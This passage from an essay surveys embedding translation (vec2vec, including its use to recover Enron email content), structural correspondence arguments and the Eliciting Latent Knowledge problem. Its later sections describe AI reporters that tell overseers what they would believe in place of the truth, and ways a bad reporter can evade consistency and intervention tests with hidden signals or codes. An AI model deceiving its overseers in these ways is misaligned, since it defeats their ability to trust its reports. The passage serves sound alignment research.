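The first three conditions allow serious mistakes. If recipes and tax forms form equally large and tight clusters, a translator could swap the two topics when translating into the other system and swap them again when translating back. The fourth condition penalizes this mistake because recipes are closer than tax forms to texts about kitchens.

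Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per model, taken from people's questions and Wikipedia answers, with no passage in both sets. They then translated new vectors and checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same passage. Three of their five main models were built on the same underlying network, and among these three the closest vector was the right one at least 99% of the time even without translation. The results are more impressive in the other 14 directions, where untranslated vectors were right about 0% of the time and vec2vec was right 82 to 100% of the time. Rival matching methods also scored about 0% in these directions, although they used the extra information that both sets came from the same texts.

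The translated vectors also contained some information about what the texts were about. For some pairs of models, an existing method for turning vectors back into text recovered some information about as many as 80% of the emails in a sample of 50 from Enron, a defunct energy company.

However, the method is fragile. On medical records, the accuracy of translations between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1 to 60%. Translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, were right between 0 and 72% of the time. For one pair of models, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the unknown model but only 1% with 10,000. Only three of 15 training runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, but an attacker with no correct pairs to check against would need another way to tell which run had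 worked.

For one pair of models, they also found that accuracy fell from 91% to 0 when they removed either the condition on similarities or the condition on travelling to the other space and back. Bad luck may explain some of this, since most runs between unrelated models fail anyway, but the result suggests that the similarities contribute to the method's accuracy.

### A relation that nobody gets to choose

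Newman's theorem is about the claim that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure. In vec2vec the relation is cosine similarity, and nobody can pick a different one after seeing the vectors. Suppose a translator pairs the soup recipe with the tax form. As Newman does, we could define a new measure of similarity for the second model, on which any two of its vectors are exactly as similar as their partners in the first. We could make any pairing of two equally large sets perfect this way. But almost every pairing is bad by cosine similarity, so a good one is informative. Søgaard gives the same reply to Newman in a footnote, saying that the match is nontrivial because the measure of distance is fixed.

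Cosines are informative only because of how people train these models. A reversible function could scramble the angles between all of a model's vectors. Every vector would still identify its text, but similar texts would no longer have similar vectors, and vec2vec would have little to match. Logic doesn't guarantee that vec2vec will work, so its success is an empirical discovery about embedding models.

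### How many matches fit

Even a definite relation can leave several possible matches between two systems. A ring of four acquaintances maps onto itself in eight ways, so there are eight equally good ways to match its members to those of a second ring whose names are unknown. Four things can be paired with four others in 24 ways. The number of these pairings that preserve a structure is 24 divided by the number of relations on four things that have that structure. Three relations have the ring structure, so eight pairings preserve it, and 12 have the chain structure, so two pairings preserve it. A symmetric relation, such as acquaintance, never determines a unique match for four things, because its structure never occurs more than 12 times. A one-way relation such as "is older than" can, because it puts four people of different ages in order, and only one pairing with another such four preserves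 that order.

Cosine similarity is symmetric too, but it comes in degrees, and this makes a big difference. Suppose one model has vectors for four words, and another has four unlabelled vectors, P, Q, R and S, with these similarities:

| Similarity | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | diamond and ruby | R and S |
| 0.6 | vault and robber | P and Q |
| 0.5 | diamond and vault | Q and R |
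| 0.4 | ruby and vault | Q and S |
| 0.3 | diamond and robber | P and R |
| 0.2 | ruby and robber | P and S |

The six numbers are all different, so each pair of words can match only the pair of vectors in its own row. The 0.9 and 0.5 rows share the word "diamond" and the vector R, so R goes with "diamond". In the same way, S goes with "ruby", Q with "vault" and P with "robber", so only one of the 24 pairings works.

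Real models never agree this exactly. If we swap "diamond" and "ruby", two of the six similarities stay the same and the other four are off by only 0.1. If the two models' similarities typically differ by about that much, the wrong pairing may fit as well as the right one. Adding more words usually helps. "Carbon", for example, is probably much closer to "diamond" than to "ruby". But words with nearly the same similarities to everything else are always the most likely to be mismatched.

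### A unique match without a meaning

Suppose the labels on the first model are lost as well. We can still match its vectors to P, Q, R and S in exactly one way, but we no longer know that any of them has to do with diamonds. Now suppose a company has four offices, and last month the pairs of offices exchanged 90, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 phone calls, in the same arrangement as the table. If we divide these numbers by 100, the offices also match P, Q, R and S in exactly one way, but nobody would conclude that the vectors are about offices.

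Jha and colleagues' attacker avoids this problem by having a working copy of the second model. The attacker can enter "robber" and compare the resulting vector with the translated ones. The meaning comes from English texts whose words people already understand, and matching only transfers it from one model to the other. If the attacker had two stolen databases and no working model for either, even a perfect match would not reveal what any of the emails were about.

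This also limits what a match between two predictors' states could show about the vault, because both states may track the diamond or both may track the camera's picture.

### When a correspondence counts

Researchers have also compared models directly with the world. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues took three language models trained on text, including BERT, and compared the similarities among their representations of colour words with the similarities among the colours, as given by CIELAB, a standard three-coordinate system for perceived colour. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the correspondence as modest but statistically significant. Abdou and colleagues already knew which word named which colour, so they measured how well a known pairing fits and did not have to discover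 the pairing.

Williams thinks the correspondence isn't enough to conclude that the models represent colours, because structural correspondences are easy to find, and he cites Newman as an early source of this worry. The correspondence could be a coincidence. Or the model might match the colours only because it matches something else that does. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts partly because the colours are similar, so a model that has learned only which words occur together would still end up with a rough copy of the colour space.

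According to Williams, a correspondence gives a system's states their content only if the system exploits the correspondence. He groups the requirements that Søgaard took from Shea into two conditions. The first is that the system's processing responds to the relations among its states. If neurons differed in colour, their shades might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to shades. The second is that the correspondence explains the system's success. Distances in a frog's neural activity might match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might respond to those neural distances, but the match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

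There is some evidence that some language models use the relation between two vectors, as Williams's first condition requires. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" They found that certain layers add a particular vector to the activations, which turns a state that would produce "Poland" into one that produces "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in the middle of other prompts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

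The second condition is harder to apply, because it depends on the model's task. Williams identifies the task by looking at what training rewarded. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that is what people would write. If developers had also trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, "Warsaw" would count as a failure, because raters prefer true answers. Training on ratings therefore rewards tracking the world more strongly, but Williams thinks that even a model trained only to predict text might track the world as a step towards predicting text.

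He proposes an experiment to find out. The city mentioned most often with a country is not always its capital. Texts about Australia, for example, may well mention Sydney more than Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then to match the patterns of mention more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. In a 2023 experiment, Chen and colleagues did part of this. They changed a model's activations for a city so that they fitted the city's real latitude and longitude less well, and the model became much worse at naming the city's country. But they did not test the patterns of mention for comparison. They also counted true answers as successes, although the models had only learned to predict text.

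### The same evidence, used for reference

Søgaard is more optimistic. He argues that if language models learned only how words relate to each other, nobody could have built bilingual dictionaries by matching the vectors of two languages without example translations. Researchers have built such dictionaries, so he concludes that the models must have learned more. He counts Jha and colleagues' results as further evidence that models' representations support this kind of alignment.

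The first step of this argument is doubtful. The words for soup and stew may occur in similar contexts in English and German because people everywhere cook in similar ways. Two models that had learned only the word patterns of their own languages could then have matching representations. The patterns would match because of facts about the world, but neither model would need to represent anything except text.

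Søgaard also claims only that the evidence supports weak reference, which is reference to some representation of the world, such as an image model's vectors or a recording of brain activity. He distinguishes this from strong reference, which is to the world itself. His claim is plausible, but it leaves open what that representation is about.

Søgaard answers the objection that a correspondence has to be exploited by saying that language models use the similarities among their vectors all the time. He cites several studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of other languages' models or of databases of facts. This evidence partly meets Williams's second condition. But a model that matches the facts better probably also matches the statistics of text better, so a correlation with performance cannot show which of the two matters. Williams's proposed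 experiment could show which one matters, at least for capitals.

Even a successful experiment might not be enough for the vault, because a state that tracks the diamond and a state that tracks the picture could both pass Williams's test. Someone would still have to decide which state to read when a person asks about the diamond.

### Do different systems find the same categories?

A match between two systems' states would be much more significant if it arose because both had found the same real divisions in the world. Lewis thought that some properties are natural whether or not anybody recognizes them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis adds the empirical claim that a wide variety of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same high-level categories, including most of the ones people use.

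Wentworth has tried to make this precise with what he calls natural latents. Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times. Anyone who knows how strongly the coin favours heads learns nothing more about the last 500 flips from the first 500. People can also estimate the bias fairly well from either half. The bias is a natural latent because the parts of the system are roughly independent once it is known, and people can recover it from any one part. The word "diamond" may pick out a similar variable, since any chip of a stone reveals the crystal structure, which people can use to predict how the rest of the stone will behave. Wentworth argues that two agents who make the same predictions can translate such variables into each other's terms, even if their models differ in other ways. No theorem can settle whether the world contains enough of these variables or whether people's words pick them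 out, and both questions remain open.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, is a similar claim about neural networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the view that images, texts and brain activity are all projections of one underlying reality, and that models trained on only one kind of projection become more alike as they improve because they are all approaching that reality. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. They claim that such networks become alike enough that one can learn to translate between their representations without paired examples.

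Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a common measure of similarity gives wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Higher scores for bigger models are therefore not enough evidence that their representations are more alike.

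To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their own captions, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled data would usually give. They did this for 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with text. On a measure that compares all the items at once, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. On another measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Only about 1% of these neighbours would match by chance (10 ÷ 1,023), whatever the width of the networks.

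They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are. Vec2vec's results don't clearly contradict this. The method relies on degrees of similarity and not just on lists of neighbours, but its best results are for pairs of text models, and it did much worse with CLIP.

Other researchers dispute how much the correction weakens the evidence for convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is lower than 0.86 but still positive. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the drop can result from how the correction treats the best score over many layers, so wider convergence remains possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

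As with the alignment maps that worked on random networks, a high similarity score alone is poor evidence that training produced the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The study attributes the similarity that remained after training to shared architecture and data. This similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

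*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge overwhelming but sees no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that unless the convergence hypothesis includes some account of what fixes a representation's content, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for representation. This is close to Newman's complaint, although here researchers can measure the relations.

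### What a translator would gain

Convergence would still help a translator. If every good predictor of the physical world has a state for diamonds, then the word "diamond" has a state to match, and a simple map may be enough to find it. People could also label the states of one well-understood system and carry the labels over to new ones, much as Jha and colleagues' attacker does with emails.

This depends on whether people's own concepts are among the shared ones. Two networks could agree on a category that no human has. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat it as a separate conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well, and they think research into how networks work internally cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true. Current models also learn from texts and pictures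 that people chose to make, so their agreement may partly reflect human habits of description. This might be an advantage for a translator, since the person at the monitor has the same habits. But the models' agreement is weaker evidence about a future system that learns mostly from its own sensors.

Convergence would help least with the question about the vault. Suppose that "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond in the vault" agree in 99 of every 100 situations that the predictors have met. The states for these two claims will then have almost the same similarities to everything else, so they will be even easier to confuse than "diamond" and "ruby" in the table. A translator that swapped them would fit nearly as well as one that did not. This would be true of each predictor that had both states, so comparing a hundred of them would help no more than studying one.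 The two claims differ only in the remaining one situation in 100, and someone would have to know where the diamond actually was to use that situation to rule out the swap.

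## Training a translator on answers people can check

In many situations, people can tell where the diamond is without examining the machine's states, for example when a robber walks into view and carries it off. They can answer questions about these situations and train a translation map on their answers. These checked answers play the same role as observation terms in a scientific theory, because their meaning is already settled and any reading of the machine's states has to fit them.

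Christiano and colleagues describe this as the natural first approach. They add a *reporter* that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in English. People train the reporter on situations in which a weak AI runs the vault, where anyone watching can tell what happened. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow its plans. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is their name for the general problem of getting a model to report what its internal states encode about things people cannot see.

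### Two reporters with the same score

The *direct translator* is one reporter that would do well in training. It finds the states that the predictor uses to keep track of the diamond and converts them into an answer. If those states record that a robber has left a fake, the direct translator answers "no", even if the video looks fine.

Another is the *human simulator*. It takes only the video and the planned actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. If the fake is good enough to fool that person, it answers "yes".

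Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because people chose questions that they could answer from the video. So the two have the same loss, and training does not favor either. But if people mislabel some situations, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator, because it copies the mistakes while the direct translator's correct answers are marked wrong.

### Counting the rules that fit

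Suppose the predictor distinguishes 20 kinds of situation, and people can check the answer in 12 of them. In the other 8, the video shows a diamond and people believe it is there but cannot be sure.

| Kinds of situation | Number | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can check | 12 | correct | correct |
| People cannot check, and the diamond is safe | 6 | yes | yes |
| People cannot check, and a robber has left a perfect fake | 2 | no | yes |

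There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible rules that answer "yes" or "no" for each of the 20 kinds. The labels fix the answers for 12 kinds, but each of the eight unchecked kinds could get either answer, so 2⁸ = 256 rules agree with every label, including the direct translator and the human simulator.

### Better-informed people

Each further kind that people learn to check halves the number of remaining rules. But if they learn to check the six safe kinds and neither kind of fake, four rules remain. Both reporters are among those four, and people can tell the two apart only by checking a fake.

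Christiano and colleagues consider having a person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong and loses points. A reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, gets it right, but it still fails if a stronger AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

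AI assistants could help people learn such facts. But training a network may uncover useful patterns much faster than even automated scientists can explain them, so people might need far more computing power than the predictor did to catch up. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". This problem is called an *ontology mismatch*, and it would leave people able to label only the video itself. *Ontology identification* is the task of finding which parts of such a model correspond to the things people talk about.

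### Consistency and simplicity

Many of the 256 rules are erratic. For example, one answers "yes" for a fake that a robber leaves by day and "no" for the same fake by night. If the eight unchecked kinds form four such day-and-night pairs, and we require the same answer for both members of a pair, 2⁴ = 16 rules remain. The human simulator is still one of them, because people's beliefs about the vault don't depend on the time of day.

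A more demanding check would compare two situations that are almost identical except that the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that reports tampering only where people could see it would look suspicious. Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the check. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they call their argument "very far from watertight".

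A preference for simpler translators may end up favouring the human simulator as the predictor grows. The direct translator seems simpler because it only has to locate a few concepts, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But that model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, and if the predictor describes the vault in terms of atoms or fields, the direct translator has to build "diamond" out of more and more variables. A limit on computing time faces the same difficulty, although it looks more promising because the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about the diamond, while the human simulator has to reason through the person's beliefs from scratch.

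### The order in which the predictor works things out

The predictor computes the predicted video last. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator seems to need the finished video. People could therefore penalise reporters that read variables late in the computation.

In the counterexample, a robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. At that point the predictor can already compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it has not yet computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so, and in this case it will be wrong. The penalty was supposed to pick out the diamond from the other links in the causal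 chain, but it favors whatever is computed early, which here is what people will believe.

### Interventions through the reporter

In early 2022, people submitted 197 proposals to a contest for better training methods. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets out the main families of proposals and a counterexample to each. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to define an intervention. We make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "the diamond is in the vault" to "the diamond is gone". Then we rerun the later parts of the computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers make sense. If the reporter reads the states that track the diamond, the change should carry through to everything that depends on the diamond.

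A bad reporter can get round this test by monitoring one unimportant part of the predictor's state, the "signal". As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If somebody has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and simulates a person answering under that supposition. The smallest change that flips the answer is now a change to the signal, so the test never changes the states that track the diamond, and the other answers still make sense.

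Several other proposals fail in instructive ways:

| Requirement on the reporter | How a bad reporter can meet it, or a good one fail |
|---|---|
| Its answers change little when the predictor's state changes little | The predictor may store sentences, in which adding "not" is a small change with a large effect on the right answer |
| It reads few of the predictor's activations | Fewer activations may be enough to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
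| Its answers help another AI to guess the predictor's state | It can hide a code in answers that nobody can check, for example about the far side of the moon |
| It grows by small steps as the predictor becomes more capable | The predictor may adopt a new way of predicting, for which adding a human simulator is easier than adding a translator |

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor happens to think, so they reject any method that could plausibly fail. They report that Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that such a method exists. Finding out what ordinary training tends to produce requires experiments.

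### What reporters have learned in practice

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. For 23 + 14, a model would accept 37 if the prompt named Alice, but reject 37 and accept 47 if it named Bob. The researchers then trained linear probes on the model's activations for Alice's easiest questions. Because the model answers Alice's questions correctly, the probes' training labels fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to output", two rules that give different answers on Bob's questions.

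On Bob's hardest questions, the probes mostly followed the correct answer. The researchers measured how often a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a false one. On average, probes trained on Bob's mistaken answers did so 53% of the time, and probes trained and tested on Alice's questions did so 87% of the time. The best method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, closed 75% of this gap. Results ranged from 40 to 92% across datasets, excluding two where the gap was too small for a meaningful figure. Contrast-Consistent Search, trained on all the questions without labels, closed only 15%.

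This is good evidence that training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit. But the rival rule was to report the model's own output rather than what a human checker would believe, and the researchers had taught the models the correct answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a probe would do if the model tracked both the truth and a person's beliefs about it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) groups these probes with LatentQA and Activation Oracles, two methods that train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model to do the reporting. A more capable reader may find information that a linear probe misses, but the count is still 256 if it learns only from checked answers.

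Another approach is to collect labels from evaluators of varying quality and tell the model the quality of the evaluator behind each label. Perhaps the model can learn how answers improve with evaluator quality and then answer as a perfect evaluator would. The Alignment Research Center objected that a model might learn only what evaluators of the qualities used in training say, and behave badly when asked to answer at a quality that never occurred in training.

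*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this approach. A language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. When the model was then asked to answer for an evaluator with no suggestibility, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree with users.

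The result is encouraging, but it goes only slightly beyond the training data. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so training had already included evaluators who rewarded the truth. The researchers also knew the right answer to every sum. An evaluator who can't detect a perfect fake gives no such reward for reporting one, no matter how the prompt describes the evaluator.

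Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general limit. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. They prove two results about highly capable systems, which always do as well as possible by their own goals:

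- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible by the evaluator's feedback is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among systems that do equally well may produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result shows that perfect labels are not enough by themselves. But it describes only what may happen, and only with methods that do not favour one such system over another. It does not rule out a method that examines a system's internal states, or one that happens to favour honest reporters, as the training of Mallen and colleagues' probes seems to have done.

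### What a finite set of easy cases can determine

Some researchers responded to the 2021 report by asking what would follow from a solution to the problem. Suppose a method takes a predictor and a finite set of easy, labelled cases, and always produces a reporter that is safe and useful. Safe means that the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and useful means that it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

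Of the 256 rules, 63 are safe and useful, and the human simulator is not one of them. These 63 give "no" for both kinds of fake and "yes" for at least one of the six safe kinds, which leaves 2⁶ − 1 possibilities.

People could use such a method repeatedly. If the reporter answers "yes" in a new case, the answer must be correct, so people can add that case to the easy set and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. In the example, every safe kind would have a "yes" after at most six rounds, and any remaining kind would be a theft. In general, if people could always find a suitable predictor for the next round, the process could stop only when it had covered every case, and a finite set of easy answers would have determined all the hard ones.

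The researchers found this hard to believe, because people sometimes have to decide how to extend a concept, and they do so based on what they care about. If an operation turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would all work, but it could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. Someone who had labelled only ordinary dogs as healthy or ill would not want a system to call this one healthy. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. The labels don't record what people want from dogs or diamonds, so it is unclear how a method could learn this difference from them.

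Critics replied that the argument begins with questions that have a clear answer, but draws its conclusion about cases in which the meaning of the question is in doubt. Nobody needs a reporter to settle whether a diamond is still "in the vault" after someone has taken it apart and reassembled it. The reporter could answer "unclear", and a planner could choose only plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". There may be many cases in which people can't see the diamond but it is clear what its being there would mean.

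A critic suggested that the reporter could extend the labels only to cases that were definitely close enough to the labelled ones, such as those that follow logically from them. The researchers answered that a system has to understand people's purposes even to know when to say "unclear". For example, mirroring a dog would harm it, while moving or rotating it would not, though all three are simple geometrical operations.

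I think the critics are right that the puzzle about values does not show that the method is impossible, and the researchers had no formal proof that it is. But the argument does show that a guarantee of safety requires more than the labels, because the same 12 labels fit 193 rules that are unsafe or useless. The guarantee has to come from something else, such as a known fact about how the predictor stores information.

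### A definition older than the physics

Arbital uses the word "diamond" to show what can go wrong when a system's model of physics changes, because the word is unusually easy to define. In its example, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an AI with unlimited computing power whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI can consider only hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms.

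Eventually its instruments detect nuclei. Since it cannot consider a world that contains nuclei, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. It will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside the simulation. The diamonds in our world no longer count, because they are not made of the kind of carbon in its definition of diamond.

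Allowing the AI to consider better physics removes this mistake, but its goal still refers to indivisible carbon atoms, which its new model doesn't contain. A sensible person would say that carbon atoms turned out to be atoms whose nuclei have six protons. Arbital reports that nobody has a general formula for making this adjustment. Even this adjustment leaves a choice about carbon-14, which has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An expert in 1900 could have labelled a million stones correctly without deciding whether a stone made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond.

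A commenter on the article objects that the difficulty comes from the toy example, since nobody would write a real AI's goals directly in terms of one physical theory. A system that learned the word "diamond" from experience could revise what it means by it as it revised its physics. This seems a fair criticism of the imaginary programmers, but a system would still face the choice about carbon-14 however it learned the word.

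Sometimes the new theory contains nothing that the old word could stand for. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls so that he can decide whether to eat meat. A helpful answer might be "yes" or "no", depending on whether animals can suffer, or might begin by explaining that "soul" is not the right notion. One commenter replies that language models are already experts at working out what people mean by such questions. That skill would help with the altruist, but it doesn't rule out the human simulator, which also has to understand the question perfectly to predict what a person would believe.

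Arbital also suggests searching a new model for anything that fits a detailed description of diamond. A carbon atom would be anything made of six things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, and bonded to four similar things at the corners of a tetrahedron. The search works only if someone already knows which relations in the model are "near" and "bonded". If those words can stand for any relation, the description is purely structural, and Newman's theorem applies.

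### How much of this is Newman's problem

In Newman's argument, the relation itself can be chosen freely. Here, the trained network fixes the relations among the predictor's states, because it determines how each state affects the others. The 12 labels fix part of what "the diamond is in the vault" applies to, leaving open only how the phrase applies to the eight unchecked kinds of situation. The labels therefore resemble the fixed observation words in Ketland's theorem, and the 256 rules are the different ways of applying the phrase to those eight kinds.

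But a reporter must compute its answers from the predictor's states, so fewer rules would be available if those states were the same for a real diamond and a perfect fake. The words "vault" and "diamond" also have a meaning before anyone looks for a matching state. Opening the vault and testing the stone could show that the human simulator's "yes" was wrong, but no fact about the three lamps could show that any of the 25 interpretations of "charged" was wrong.

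Newman's argument accounts best for the arbitrary rules, such as one that calls a fake a diamond only at night. Limiting complexity, requiring consistency and testing on new situations all help to remove these rules. The human simulator, by contrast, tracks something real that has its own causes and that people can describe in a few words, and it fits the labels because people produced them. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers already share all their variables and agree on what each question refers to, so no mismatch of ontologies can arise in their proof. The evaluation simulator still appears, so even having a perfect dictionary between the machine's states and English would not guarantee that the reporter uses it.
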